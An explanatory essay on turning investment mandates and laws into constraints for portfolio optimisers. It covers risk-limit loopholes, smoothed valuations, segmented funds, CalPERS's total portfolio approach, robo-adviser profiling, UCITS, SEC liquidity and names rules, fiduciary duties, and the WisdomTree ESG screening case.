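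An expected-shortfall limit still fails to constrain a trader who doesn't care how large an extreme loss is. Armstrong and Brigo studied such traders in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (2017), including those whose own losses stop when they lose their jobs. They proved that in many standard market models, neither a VaR limit nor an expected-shortfall limit reduces the utility these traders can reach. An algorithm would treat extreme losses the same way if its objective stopped counting losses beyond a certain size.

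*The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019) traces the fault to the fact that doubling a position doubles its expected shortfall. Suppose a trader is paid €30,000 for a contract that has a 0.1% chance of costing the trader €1 million. In the worst 5% of cases, the average payout is €20,000, which is less than the premium, so the contract's expected shortfall is minus €10,000. A thousand of these contracts have an expected shortfall of minus €10 million, so the trader can sell as many as the market will buy without reaching the limit.

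That example needs a premium of 30 times the expected payout. At a 95% confidence level, the loophole exists only where the premium is more than 20 times the expected payout. In the standard model, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.27 and a one-year horizon, this happens only for market falls of more than 11 standard deviations. So the practical danger is much smaller than the theorem suggests, at least for large share indices. A bigger worry is a risk model that underestimates the probability of a disaster, because a normal premium then looks too high for the expected payout.

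Armstrong and Brigo would replace the VaR or expected shortfall limit with one on expected utility, using the risk manager's utility function, which penalises large losses more than proportionally. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) keeps the VaR or expected shortfall limit but applies it continuously rather than only to the final result. A continuous limit restrains the trader if it is strict enough relative to the Sharpe ratio of the risky asset. It is also easier to adopt than a limit on expected utility, since many funds already calculate their risk every day.

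Neither repair provides better data. Ten years of monthly returns contain only three observations in the worst 2.5%, and Norges Bank warned in 2015 that a single extreme observation could significantly affect the result. NBIM's *Stress testing* adds that future crises may unfold differently from past ones, so the fund also tests its portfolio against invented scenarios.

### Exposures the risk model does not see

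A typical risk model divides each share's return into a part driven by common factors, such as industry or company size, and a part specific to the company. Specific risks largely cancel out in a big portfolio, so they add little to the model's estimate of total risk. If the manager's forecasts use a characteristic that the model lacks, the model estimates almost no common risk from betting on it, and an optimiser takes a large position. Researchers call this mismatch between forecasts, constraints and risk factors the factor alignment problem.

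Suppose an index holds 100 shares in equal amounts, each with a specific volatility of 30%. The manager likes 50 of them because of some characteristic, puts 2% of the fund into each and holds none of the others. If the specific returns are independent, tracking error is 3%. Now suppose a hidden factor with a volatility of 3% also moves the favoured shares together, and the other 50 in the opposite direction. This adds only 1% to the variance of any one share, so a modeller could easily miss it. But it doesn't cancel out across the fund, so it doubles the variance of active return and raises true tracking error to 4.2%, above the mandate's limit.

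Estimates from real portfolios tend to mix this problem with others. In the simulation by Boyd and colleagues described earlier, ordinary estimation error also contributed to the gap between forecast and realised volatility. In their 2009 review of the Norwegian fund for the Ministry, Ang, Goetzmann and Schaefer concluded that common factors could explain about 70% of the fund's active returns. Many of its seemingly separate bets therefore depended partly on the same factors.

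The simplest correction is to add the manager's own signals to the risk model as factors. Saxena and Stubbs proposed a more general one, the alpha alignment factor. Their method splits the forecasts into a part that the model's factors explain and a remainder, then treats the remainder as one more factor with its own volatility. Exposure to it now adds to the portfolio's estimated risk. Someone still has to estimate that volatility, and if the estimate is too high, the optimiser will discard good forecasts. A minimum overlap with the benchmark, like Norway's 60%, is cruder but needs no risk model.

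### Smoothed valuations

Private assets give an optimiser another way to reduce measured risk. Nobody trades an office building every day, so its reported value comes from periodic appraisals, which tend to lag behind the market. A common model of this is

reported return = (1 − a) × true return + a × previous reported return

where a is between 0 and 1. If true returns are independent over time, reported volatility is √[(1 − a) ÷ (1 + a)] times true volatility. At a = 0.6, it is exactly half. The correlation with shares also falls, to 80% of its true value.

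Understated risk figures can distort an equal-risk budget, under which property and shares should each supply half of a portfolio's variance. In this example, property has a true volatility of 20% and a true correlation of 0.8 with shares, but the reported figures are 10% and 0.64. Shares have a volatility of 16%. Using the reported figures, the optimiser puts 62% of the money into property instead of 44% and forecasts a portfolio volatility of 11.1%. The portfolio's true volatility is 17.6%, and property supplies 68% of the variance.

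The standard correction reverses the formula. The analyst estimates a from the correlation between successive reported returns, then calculates the true return as (reported return − a × previous reported return) ÷ (1 − a). The analyst can also model the asset partly on similar listed companies, whose prices react at once.

The lag has shown up in the Norwegian fund's property valuations. In 2022 its listed property did badly while the value of its unlisted property hardly moved, and in 2023 it wrote down the unlisted property significantly. Yet Norges Bank found that correcting for smoothing barely changed the measured tracking error of the unlisted property. The correction raises volatility but also makes the returns look more like those of the benchmark, and the two effects roughly offset each other. The fund's Sharpe ratio didn't change either, as one would expect when unlisted property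 is 1.8% of the fund, so that result offers little reassurance to a pension fund with a quarter of its money in private assets.

The choice of model matters more for larger holdings. Norges Bank's *Regulation of unlisted investments in the management mandate* (2023) estimated how buying private equity would affect the fund's tracking error, using a model from the data company MSCI that gives higher volatility than the bank's own calculations. Tracking error would rise from 0.36 to 0.76 percentage points with 3% of the fund in private equity, and to 1.20 with 5%. Under the most turbulent conditions since 2012, the figures would have been 1.23 and 1.94, the second far above the limit of 1.25. The fund couldn't have sold its private equity quickly to get back under the limit.

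### Forecast risk and realised risk

The trustees still have to decide whether their 4% limit applies to forecast or realised tracking error. Forecast risk comes from a model and today's holdings, so an algorithm can check it before every trade. Realised risk comes from actual returns, so it doesn't depend on the model's assumptions, but it is noisy and can only be measured afterwards. A manager whose true tracking error is always 3.5% has about an 11% chance of a realised figure above 4% over 36 months. It makes sense to apply the hard limit to the forecast and use realised returns to check the forecast's accuracy. At the Norwegian fund, forecast and realised risk have matched well over the past five years.

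A limit on forecast risk can force a manager to trade even when the manager's views haven't changed. Suppose the pension fund has a forecast tracking error of 3%, and market volatility doubles. The forecast for the same holdings rises to 6%, and the 4% cap requires the manager to cut every active position by a third. The penalty in the objective leads to even larger cuts. Variance is four times as high, so if the return forecasts haven't changed, the optimiser cuts each position to a quarter of its size. These cuts may be right if the extra risk will last. But expected returns often rise in a crisis too, trading is expensive, and other funds with similar limits may be selling the same assets.

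Norges Bank's *Framework for the management of the Government Pension Fund Global* (2014) warned that models based on past data can overestimate risk in volatile periods and underestimate it in calm ones, which would lead the fund to take more risk before a crisis and less after it. In 2008 the fund's forecast tracking error rose above its limit of 1.5 percentage points, and the Ministry later judged that cutting the active positions would have been a mistake. Active management did very well in 2009, so selling would have been costly, but a manager with worse positions could have used the same argument to keep them.

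One of several remedies Norway has tried is to change how its fund calculates tracking error. The fund used to use daily returns, with the most weight on recent days, and now uses three years of weekly returns. If volatility triples for three months after a long calm, the forecast from a fast-reacting model will roughly triple, while an equally weighted three-year average will rise by only 29%. The slower model avoids a forced sale but understates the risk during the crisis and overstates it for years afterwards. The fund's measured tracking error fell by 0.09 points between 2021 and 2025, mainly because the pandemic had dropped out of the data.

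The fund also keeps a large buffer, using about a third of its limit. Norges Bank designed the expected-shortfall limit not to be absolutely binding, and suggested that in turbulent markets people should decide whether a breach requires any trades. An algorithm can follow a similar rule if it checks whether its own trades or the market caused the breach. It does this by recalculating the risk forecast for the new holdings with the old covariance matrix, and for the old holdings with the new one. If its own trades caused the breach, it must reverse them. If the market did, it can stop adding risk and refer the decision to a person, provided the mandate allows enough time.

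## What happens when money or clients are divided into segments?

Large funds usually divide their money into segments by asset class or by manager, and give each segment its own objective and limits. This makes a risk budget harder to run than if one manager, or one algorithm, controlled every position. Firms that serve many small savers instead sort their clients into risk profiles, such as "cautious" or "balanced", and give everyone in a profile much the same portfolio.

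Funds divide money among specialists because few people know both private loans and Japanese shares well, and a board can hold each specialist to account if each has a separate benchmark. Grouping clients into profiles makes it affordable to serve someone with €5,000, because the firm designs and tests five portfolios rather than a hundred thousand. It also helps firms meet suitability rules, which require advice to fit the client. But an algorithm working within a segment optimizes for that segment's objective, which may differ from that of the whole fund or of a particular client.

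### Why separate limits don't add up

Suppose a fund splits its money equally among n managers, each with tracking error T, and any two managers' active returns have a correlation of ρ. The fund's tracking error is

T × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n]

With T at 4%, this gives:

| Correlation between managers | Two managers | Ten managers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | 3.2% | 2.4% |
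| 1 (identical positions) | 4.0% | 4.0% |

A fund that wants to limit its overall tracking error to 4% can therefore allow each of its ten managers 12.6% if it assumes they are independent. But if the correlation between them turns out to be 0.3, the fund's tracking error will be 7.7%. If it allows each manager only 4%, it cannot exceed its limit, but it may end up paying ten active fees for something close to an index fund. Some of the managers' trades will cancel out, as when one buys the shares another is selling and the fund pays the trading costs of both.

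Algorithms could increase the correlation. Ten managers who use the same forecasting model, or ten agents built on the same language model, may well favour the same shares. Their separate limits would then provide little diversification.

### The cost of decentralisation

Van Binsbergen, Brandt and Koijen (2008), in *Optimal Decentralized Investment Management*, modelled a chief investment officer who divides a fund among managers, each of whom invests within one asset class. They found that this arrangement can be very costly for the officer, and studied three causes. The first is lost diversification, because no manager considers what the others hold. The second is that the officer can't observe how much risk each manager is willing to take. The third is that the managers and the fund have different horizons. For example, a bond manager judged every year will regard a 30-year bond as risky,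 even though it may be the safest asset available to a fund that owes pensions in 30 years.

Their remedy is to design each manager's benchmark so that a manager acting in its own interest chooses the portfolio the officer wants. Suppose an equity manager's forecasts lead it to hold 10 percentage points more in banks than its benchmark does. The officer wants only 4 points more than the index, because the bond manager already lends heavily to banks. The officer can give the equity manager a benchmark with 6 points less in banks than the index, so that adding the usual 10 points puts the manager 4 points above the index.

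This works only if the officer knows how cautious the manager is. A manager who had the same forecasts but penalised risk half as much would add 20 points and end up 14 points above the index. Van Binsbergen and colleagues found that uncertainty about managers' risk appetites raises the cost of decentralisation and the value of a well-designed benchmark.

If the managers are optimisers that the fund owns, much of this uncertainty disappears, because the officer can read or set the penalty in each one. The officer could also collect the specialists' forecasts and let a single optimiser choose all the positions. This would account for correlations between segments, but it would blur accountability, because a specialist with poor results could blame the central optimiser for cutting the best positions.

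### What limits inside a segment cost, and when they help

Dividing money into segments can lower the transfer coefficient, which Clarke, de Silva and Thorley introduced in *Portfolio Constraints and the Fundamental Law of Active Management* (2002). The pension manager in the previous section had an information ratio of 0.4 from choosing companies and 0.3 from choosing countries, for a combined 0.5. If the trustees fix the amount invested in each country and hire a separate manager for each, nobody can choose between countries. The information ratio falls to 0.4, so the transfer coefficient is 0.8. At 3% tracking error, the expected active return drops from 1.5% to 1.2%.

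That calculation assumes the forecasts are as good as the manager believes. If the manager wrongly believes they have country skill, the undivided fund still uses part of its risk budget on countries and has an expected return of 0.96%. Fixing the country amounts would then raise the expected return to 1.2%. On these numbers, the restriction is worthwhile if there is less than about a 44% chance that the country skill is real.

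Jagannathan and Ma showed in *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios* (2003) how even a "wrong" constraint can help in this way. They studied portfolios that minimise variance, with and without a ban on short positions. The ban gives the same portfolio as an optimiser without a ban that replaces each estimated covariance Sᵢⱼ with

Sᵢⱼ − mᵢ − mⱼ

where mᵢ is the ban's shadow price for share i (when the optimiser minimises half the variance). The shadow price is positive only for shares that the optimiser would like to sell short. These tend to be shares with high estimated covariances, which are also the ones most likely to be overestimates. The ban therefore shrinks the estimates that most need shrinking.

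Suppose share A has a volatility of 20%, share B has a volatility of 30%, and their estimated correlation is 0.9. Without a ban on short selling, the optimiser puts 164% of the money into A and −64% into B, for a forecast volatility of 17.6%. With the ban, it holds only A, which is the portfolio it would choose without the ban if B's volatility were 25% and the correlation were 0.8. If the correlation really is 0.9, the ban raises volatility from 17.6% to 20%. But if it is 0.6, the ban lowers volatility from 26% to 20%.

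The result shows that limits are more useful when estimates are poor, and that the transfer coefficient overstates how much they hurt performance in such cases. It doesn't justify every limit in a mandate. But an experienced investor who insists on a maximum for each asset class may be sensibly correcting the optimiser's inputs without thinking of it that way.

### One objective for the whole fund

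The total portfolio approach drops targets for asset classes and judges each investment by what it contributes to the whole fund. The California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS), the largest US public pension fund, switched to it on 1 July 2026, after its board approved the change in November 2025. The board previously set a target and a permitted range for each asset class, and used 11 benchmarks. Under CalPERS's *Public Employees' Retirement Fund Investment Policy* (2026), the board instead sets a reference portfolio of 75% global shares and 25% US Treasury bonds, and a 4-percentage-point limit on active risk, the fund's term for forecast tracking error against that portfolio. Staff can invest in whatever they expect to do best within that limit and a few others, such as a 20% cap on borrowing.

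CalPERS staff made the case to the board in *Asset Liability Management* (2025), arguing that decisions made by asset class can lead to too much diversification and leave the fund without a formal standard for total risk. They calculated that the old ranges and other permitted discretion amounted to about 4.5 points of active risk, so the new limit is slightly tighter than what the board had implicitly allowed.

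The policy tells staff to maximise expected return within the board's risk tolerance. An optimiser given only that instruction would usually run at the full 4 points, because nothing penalises risk below the cap, whereas staff expect to use 2.5 to 3.5 points. If the limit is breached, staff must notify the board's investment committee, explain the cause and discuss possible responses, taking account of trading costs and how easily the assets can be sold. Because a breach doesn't force a trade, the limit is in practice a soft target, and coding it as a hard constraint would change the fund's policy.

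Estimates of the fund's current active risk depend on the model used. CalPERS's *Trust Level Review* (2026) puts active risk at 2.35 points on 30 June 2026, just below the expected range. For the same date, Wilshire's *Performance Review* (2026), written by a consultant to the board, puts the portfolio's risk relative to the same reference portfolio at 4.57 points. Wilshire's figure is higher even though it covers only differences in asset allocation, not the choice of individual shares and managers, so the gap probably comes from different assumptions about the assets' volatilities and correlations. Wilshire also expects the portfolio to return about one percentage point a year more than the reference portfolio over ten years, which implies an information ratio of 0.22 on its own risk figure and 0.43 on CalPERS's.

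The limit applies to CalPERS's figure, so there is no breach. But private assets made up about 36% of the fund in June, so lagging valuations matter much more than at the Norwegian fund. CalPERS acknowledges in its policy that measured active risk may differ from realised risk because of modelling errors and late valuations. Its investment chief, Stephen Gilmore, says the fund can hold more private assets than in the past, according to Preqin's *US pension fund CalPERS adopts total portfolio approach* (2026). Under a single limit, an optimiser would favour whichever assets look safest in the risk model. The old asset-class ranges capped the damage from errors in the risk model, much as the ban on short positions does in Jagannathan and Ma's work. The remaining caps mostly apply to single deals and partners. For example, the investment chief may commit at most $3 billion to one private equity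 fund without the committee's approval.

Board members also had a broader worry about whether the change meant more risk than was warranted in an unsteady market, according to Pension Policy International's *CalPERS becomes first US pension to adopt total portfolio approach*. Staff forecast that volatility would rise from 12.0% to 12.7%, and the loss in a repeat of the 2007–09 crisis from 41% to 43%, for an expected return of 6.9% instead of 6.8%. But the extra risk comes mainly from choosing 75% shares. The board could have adopted the same approach with a 70/30 reference portfolio, for which staff forecast a volatility of 11.9%.

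A tracking-error limit doesn't control total risk by itself, as Roll's work showed. CalPERS therefore also monitors how strongly the whole fund responds to the stock market. In June it estimated this sensitivity at 74.6%, within its operating range of 70% to 80%. At that level, a 10% fall in shares would typically reduce the fund's value by about 7.5%. Neither this measure nor active risk covers the fund's liabilities. Using mid-2025 data, CalPERS estimated a 39% chance that its assets would fall below 70% of its liabilities at some point over five years.

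Supporters point to results at other funds. Markets Media's *CalPERS is First U.S. Pension to Adopt Total Portfolio Approach* cites a March 2025 survey in which 26 large funds using the approach had beaten funds with asset-class targets by 1.3% a year over ten years. That is a large difference, but the approach may not be the cause. Funds that chose it may also have had better staff, or held more shares in a decade when shares did well. CalPERS has only used it since July, which is far too short a time to judge.

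The main advantage when using an algorithm is that the objective is closer to what the client wants and includes the correlations between segments. I would still keep wide limits on assets with unreliable risk estimates.

### From a questionnaire to a portfolio

Segments of clients begin with a questionnaire. A robo-adviser, an online service that chooses portfolios automatically, might ask five questions worth one to five points each, add up the points and look up the total:

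| Score | Profile | Shares | Bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–9 | Cautious | 20% | 80% |
| 10–14 | Moderate | 40% | 60% |
| 15–19 | Balanced | 60% | 40% |
| 20–25 | Growth | 80% | 20% |

A saver scores 4 for her long horizon, 2 for an unsteady income, 2 for experience, 3 for her aims and 3 for how she would react to a 20% loss. Her total of 14 puts her in the "moderate" segment. If she had given a slightly bolder answer about the loss, she would have been "balanced". Based on the previous section's figures for shares and bonds, her portfolio's volatility would then have been 10.1% instead of 7.7%.

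The width of the bands matters less than this suggests. Suppose shares return 4% more than cash with volatility of 16%, and a client's ideal portfolio is half shares and half cash. Under the mean-variance objective, holding 40% or 60% in shares costs the client the equivalent of only 0.04% a year. But if the ideal is 20% and the client gets 60%, the cost is 1.6% a year. Measuring clients' risk tolerance more accurately could therefore help far more than adding bands.

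Adding up the points also introduces error, because a fearless client who will need the money next year can get the same total as a nervous one with 20 years to wait. The firm can avoid this by scoring clients' ability to bear risk separately from their willingness and using the lower score.

Klement's review *Investor Risk Profiling* (2015) concluded that risk questionnaires typically explain less than 15% of the differences in how much investors hold in risky assets. In *Retail Financial Advice* (2017), Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues found that among advised Canadian households, clients' characteristics, including their stated risk tolerance, explained about 12% of the variation in the share of risky assets. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to about 30%, and advisers' own portfolios strongly predicted those of their clients. These figures describe what people hold rather than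 what would suit them, so the link between scores and holdings may be weak partly because advisers ignore good scores.

A robo-adviser applies the same rule to all its clients, but different firms apply different rules. In its *Report on Digital Investment Advice* (2016), FINRA, which oversees US brokers, cited a comparison of the portfolios that several services recommended for a 27-year-old saving for retirement. The proportion in shares ranged from 51% to 90%. In *How Risk Profiles of Investors Affect Robo-Advised Portfolios*, Boreiko and Massarotti (2020) studied 53 services in the US and Germany. They found that portfolios differed between risk profiles, but also varied substantially between services for the same profile. Firms may have changed their rules since these comparisons were made. Some of the variation could reflect reasonable disagreement about future returns, but a client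 can't tell how much.

The bands also leave out most of the client's finances. If the saver has €100,000 in a "balanced" portfolio and another €100,000 in her employer's shares, 80% of her money is in shares and 50% is in one company. If she owes €20,000 on a credit card at 18% interest, repaying it would almost certainly beat any of the four portfolios. The algorithm can't recommend this if it only chooses between those portfolios, however accurate her score is. A single score also can't describe someone who wants to take little risk with next year's school fees and more with an inheritance.

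### Accounts for goals and learned preferences

Goals-based accounts deal with the last of these problems. The mental-accounts method of Das, Markowitz and colleagues, described earlier, can give each goal its own loss limit and portfolio.

Dividing money this way sacrifices little or no efficiency. When short positions are allowed, Das and colleagues prove that the accounts add up to an efficient portfolio. Each account combines the same two components, the least volatile portfolio and a tilt towards higher expected returns, and the size of the tilt is proportional to 1/λ. With 60% of the money in a retirement account with λ of 4, and 40% in a boat account with λ of 1, the weighted average of 1/λ is 0.55, so the total is the portfolio that an optimiser would choose for a single account with λ of about 1.8. If short positions are banned, the loss of efficiency is very small. Goal accounts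 avoid the loss of diversification that comes with separate managers, because every account can use the same assets and forecasts, while each manager can choose from only part of the market.

The method still needs thresholds and probabilities from the client. Another approach is to infer preferences from choices. In *Robo-Advising* (2021), Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues designed a reinforcement-learning system that has to estimate the investor's risk aversion. It sometimes prompts the investor to choose a portfolio, which takes time and effort, and otherwise invests according to its latest estimate. They prove that its performance approaches that of an adviser who knew the investor's preferences from the start. It can do better than the investor alone, because it averages out mistakes in individual choices.

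That helps if the mistakes are random. But many people become more cautious after a crash, and a system that takes each choice as a true preference would then sell shares at low prices. In *Personalized Robo-Advising* (2022), Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou model a client whose risk profile varies with personal circumstances, market returns and the economy. Asking the client often keeps the system's information current but also brings in more of the client's passing moods. In their model, it is better to ask less often when these biases are strong, and they argue that resisting the client's urge to sell in a downturn can improve returns.

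It is hard to tell a mood from a real change, though. A client who wants to sell during a recession may be panicking, or may have just lost their job. The system can't tell which from portfolio choices alone, so it should ask about income and upcoming expenses before overriding the request.

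## How are laws and client restrictions turned into constraints?

Clients chose most of the limits discussed so far, but the law adds others. Some are rules with thresholds. For example, a European fund may normally put at most 5% of its assets in one company's securities, and a program can check that before every trade. Others are standards that need judgment, such as the duty to act in a client's best interest. Courts and regulators decide whether the manager met the standard in the circumstances, often long afterwards.

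A tobacco ban is easy to code once somebody has listed the tobacco companies. Most legal thresholds take more work.

### The European 5/10/40 limits

UCITS are funds that managers can sell to the public throughout the EU. Under the UCITS Directive, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, a fund may invest no more than 5% of its assets in securities from one issuer. Member States may raise this to 10%, but the holdings above 5% may then total at most 40% of the fund. If w_g is the share of the fund invested in issuer g, the limits are:

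- w_g ≤ 0.10 for every issuer
- the sum of all w_g above 0.05 ≤ 0.40

The 10% cap is a simple linear constraint, but the 40% limit is not. A holding of 5.0% doesn't count towards it at all, while a holding of 5.1% counts in full. An optimiser can handle the jump with a yes/no variable z_g for each issuer:

- w_g ≤ 0.05 + 0.05z_g
- v_g ≥ w_g − 0.05(1 − z_g), and v_g ≥ 0
- the sum of all v_g ≤ 0.40

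When z_g is 0, the holding can't exceed 5% and the counted amount v_g can be zero. When z_g is 1, the holding can reach 10% and all of it counts. Problems with yes/no variables take longer to solve, so a programmer might cap every holding at 5% instead. That is legal, but it can keep the fund further from its index than the rule requires. Suppose six companies each make up 8% of an index, for a total of 48%. A 5% cap limits the fund to 30% in these companies, 18 percentage points below the index. The actual rule allows five holdings of 8% and one of 5%, which leaves the fund 3 points below.

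The jump also means that a fund can break the law by moving halfway between two legal portfolios. With 16 issuers, one portfolio might hold 10% in each of the first four and 5% in each of the others, while a second holds 10% in each of the next four and 5% in each of the rest. Both comply, but a manager who makes half the trades from one to the other, perhaps to save costs, holds 7.5% in each of eight issuers. Those eight holdings total 60%, well above the limit.

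The program also needs data on which companies belong to the same group, because the Directive treats them as one issuer. Holdings of 4% in each of three subsidiaries count as 12%, which exceeds the limit unless the Member State uses its option to allow 20% for a group. Other limits apply to government bonds, deposits and funds that track an index.

If price changes push a fund over a limit, the Directive requires the fund to make correcting the excess a priority in its sales, taking account of its investors' interests, but doesn't require an immediate sale. A hard constraint on holdings would remove that leeway. A closer translation forbids purchases that create or add to an excess and penalizes any excess caused by price changes.

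### The US limit on illiquid holdings

US mutual funds let investors withdraw money daily, so the law limits how much they can buy of assets that are hard to sell. Under the federal rule *Liquidity risk management programs* (eCFR), a fund may not buy an illiquid investment if such investments would then exceed 15% of its net assets. The constraint therefore applies to purchases rather than holdings. Each purchase must either be of a liquid asset or leave illiquid investments at no more than 15% of net assets.

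The order of trades matters too. A fund with 14% in illiquid assets can sell three percentage points of them and then buy four, ending at exactly 15%. If it buys first, it reaches 18% and breaks the rule, although the final portfolio is the same. An optimiser that calculates only the final portfolio would not detect the breach.

A fund can also exceed the 15% limit on illiquid assets without buying anything. Suppose it has $100 million, of which $12 million is illiquid, and investors withdraw $25 million. If the manager pays them by selling liquid assets, the illiquid share rises to 16%. The people running the fund's liquidity programme must then report to its board within one business day, explaining the cause and how they plan to get back to 15% within a reasonable period. If the fund is still above the limit after 30 days, the board must assess whether the plan remains in the fund's best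 interest. Code can send the alert, but under the rule people must make the plan.

An investment is illiquid if the fund reasonably expects to be unable to sell it within seven calendar days in current conditions without significantly changing the investment's market value. The fund has to consider the trade sizes it reasonably anticipates, so the same share can be liquid for a small fund and illiquid for a large one. Suppose a $100 million fund can sell $1 million of a share in a week without moving the price much, and expects to sell a fifth of any position at once. The firm might then classify positions above $5 million as illiquid. An optimiser using that cut-off could fill the fund with $4.9 million positions in similar shares. None would count towards the 15% limit on illiquid investments, even though selling them all would take about five weeks. The firm should therefore also test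 how long it would take to meet a large withdrawal.

### The US fund-names rule

A fund whose name suggests a focus, such as "clean energy", must have a policy of investing at least 80% of its assets accordingly under normal circumstances. The eCFR gives the test, which for ordinary holdings is linear:

sum of (c_i − 0.8) × V_i ≥ 0

V_i is the value of holding i, and c_i is 1 if the holding fits the name and 0 if it doesn't. The fund must generally count derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on another asset, at their notional amount, the value of the exposure they provide. It may leave out cash and short-term Treasury securities up to the notional amount. Consider a fund with $60 million in clean-energy shares, $20 million in other shares, $20 million in cash and a futures contract on $20 million of clean-energy shares.

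| Method | In line with the name | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures at their market value, about zero | $60 million | $100 million | 60% |
| Futures at notional amount, cash included | $80 million | $120 million | 67% |
| Futures at notional amount, cash excluded | $80 million | $100 million | 80% |

All three are plausible ways to code "80% of assets", but only the last makes the fund compliant. It needs one extra variable for the excluded cash, so the constraint stays linear.

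Deciding c_i is the difficult part. The terms in a fund's name must be consistent with their plain English meaning or established industry use, but reasonable people may disagree about a utility with both wind farms and gas plants. According to Faegre Drinker's *The SEC Proposes Amendments to N-PORT Filings*, guidance from February 2026 indicates that a fund with "growth" or "value" in its name may not need an 80% policy if other words modify the meaning.

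The 80% test applies when the fund invests, and the fund must review its holdings at least quarterly. If it finds that it has fallen below 80%, it must use future investments to restore compliance as soon as reasonably practicable, and within 90 days at most. The SEC (2026), the US markets regulator, set the compliance date for these amendments at 11 June 2026 for fund groups with at least $1 billion and 11 December 2026 for smaller ones.

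Even a fund that meets the 80% test can have a misleading name. An optimiser for a "clean energy" fund could put 80% in solar companies and the rest in coal mines if coal had the best forecast returns. The fund would pass the test, but the rule expressly allows a regulator to object to the name.

### Why no threshold captures loyalty

In the EU, suitability depends on the client's knowledge, finances and objectives. US investment advisers are fiduciaries, meaning they must act for their clients with loyalty and care. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) explain why the law leaves such duties open-ended. Clients can't foresee every situation or afford to negotiate for each one, so any contract is incomplete. Broad duties cover the gaps, and a court can decide afterwards what the parties would have agreed. A longer list of thresholds would still be incomplete,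 because it too would be written in advance.

Benthall and Shekman propose a procedure for designing or auditing a system that acts for a fiduciary:

1. Identify the context, since a fund manager's duties differ from a doctor's.
2. Identify the principals, the people whose interests count.
3. Assess their best interests, and combine them if there are several principals.
4. Align the system with those interests, which is how they interpret loyalty.
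5. Follow the professional standards of the field, which is how they interpret care.

The context and the principals have to be settled first because no technical method can supply them. For the pension fund, somebody has to decide whether the system serves the trustees, today's pensioners or all members, including those who will retire in 2060. If members' interests conflict, the duty of impartiality requires that neither self-interest nor favouritism influence the balance between them, but it doesn't require equal weights. Of two funds with the same weights in their code, one could therefore comply and the other not, because compliance depends partly on why the weights were chosen.

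Courts turn broad duties into narrower ones, such as keeping records or getting the best execution of a client's instructions. Benthall and Shekman also cite the prudent investor rule, which aligns a trustee's duty of care with modern portfolio theory. The rule supports using an objective like Markowitz's, but trustees still have to decide how much risk to accept.

Suppose a robo-adviser codes loyalty to clients as a limit: it never recommends the firm's own fund if that fund costs over 0.10 percentage points a year more than an equivalent. If its objective includes the firm's revenue, it will recommend the firm's fund whenever the gap is 0.10 points or less. A client with €100,000 could then pay €100 a year more than necessary without any recommendation breaking the limit. Lowering the limit reduces this cost but leaves the conflict of interest in place. A better approach is to remove revenue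 from the objective, then change the revenue figures in a test and see whether any recommendation changes. This test may still miss a bias that the model learned from past advisers who earned commission.

### When a legal category stands in for risk

Insurers have to hold capital against the bonds they own, and in the US the amount depends on each bond's credit rating. For years regulators sorted bonds into six classes. Before tax adjustments, a life insurer had to hold capital equal to 0.4% of a bond's value if the bond was rated A− or higher, and 1.3% if it was rated in the BBB range. An insurer choosing between two A-rated bonds, one yielding 4.0% and the other 4.6%, would have needed the same capital for either. On $100 million, the second bond would have earned an extra $600,000 a year, although its higher yield probably meant that investors considered it riskier.

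Becker and Ivashina (2015), in *Reaching for Yield in the Bond Market*, tested whether insurers exploit this by comparing their purchases of US corporate bonds with those of pension and mutual funds, which don't face these capital charges. Insurers favoured the higher-rated classes, as the regulators intended. But among bonds with the same rating, they systematically favoured those with higher yields and with higher prices for insurance against default. The pattern appeared in new issues and in later trading, and remained after controls for liquidity and duration (sensitivity to interest rates). It was strongest during economic expansions and among insurers more tightly constrained by the capital requirement. The bonds they chose didn't perform better afterwards, but their returns were more volatile.

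The evidence is observational, but a simple taste for yield would not easily explain the link with tight capital requirements. An optimiser that maximises yield minus the cost of capital would do the same thing more thoroughly, buying the highest-yielding bonds in each class until it reached some other limit. In 2021 US regulators moved life insurers to a scale of 20 categories, which leaves less room to do this within each class but doesn't remove the incentive. A direct fix is to add a penalty based on market estimates of default risk. As a related safeguard, the UCITS Directive forbids managers to rely solely or mechanically on credit ratings to judge creditworthiness.

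### Exclusions that depend on data

It can be unclear whether "no tobacco" rules out a supermarket that sells cigarettes, as discussed in the first section. The SEC brought a case against WisdomTree, a New York fund manager, over a similar question. From March 2020 to November 2022, WisdomTree told investors and the board of three exchange-traded funds that the funds would avoid companies involved in fossil fuels or tobacco. In the prospectuses, it promised to exclude them "regardless of revenue measures", as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Action Shows SEC Enforcement Still Focused on ESG* (2024) reports. But according to the SEC's order, quoted in NYU's record of the case, the funds held companies that mined and transported coal, extracted and distributed natural gas, and sold tobacco in shops.

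WisdomTree's screens used outside vendors' data, which didn't identify every company involved. *WisdomTree Fine*, a summary by the compliance software firm SteelEye, adds that the fossil-fuel screen didn't cover all sectors and so missed gas utilities. According to SteelEye's timeline, WisdomTree knew the data had limitations when it launched the funds, and internal reports showed fossil-fuel holdings by September 2020. The SEC also found that WisdomTree had no policies or procedures for the screening (ThinkAdvisor, *WisdomTree Hit With $4M Fine Over ESG Funds*, 2024). WisdomTree paid $4 million without admitting or denying the findings (Chang, *WisdomTree to Pay $4m Penalty Over ESG-Marketed Funds*, 2024).

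The promise was to hold nothing in any company involved in tobacco, but the code excluded only companies that the vendor had flagged. Even with a good screen, a fund can break an absolute promise. Suppose 40 of 500 companies are involved in tobacco and the vendor flags 36 of them. A fund that picks 100 of the other 464 at random has a 62% chance of holding at least one of the four that the vendor missed. An optimiser may be more likely to pick one if tobacco sellers tend to have high forecast returns.

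A blank field in the vendor's data should therefore not count as "not involved". The program can have a third category, "unknown", and exclude those companies until somebody has checked them. This reduces diversification somewhat and takes some staff time. The alternative is to promise less, as WisdomTree did in November 2022 when it narrowed its definition of fossil-fuel activities and disclosed the limits of its data.

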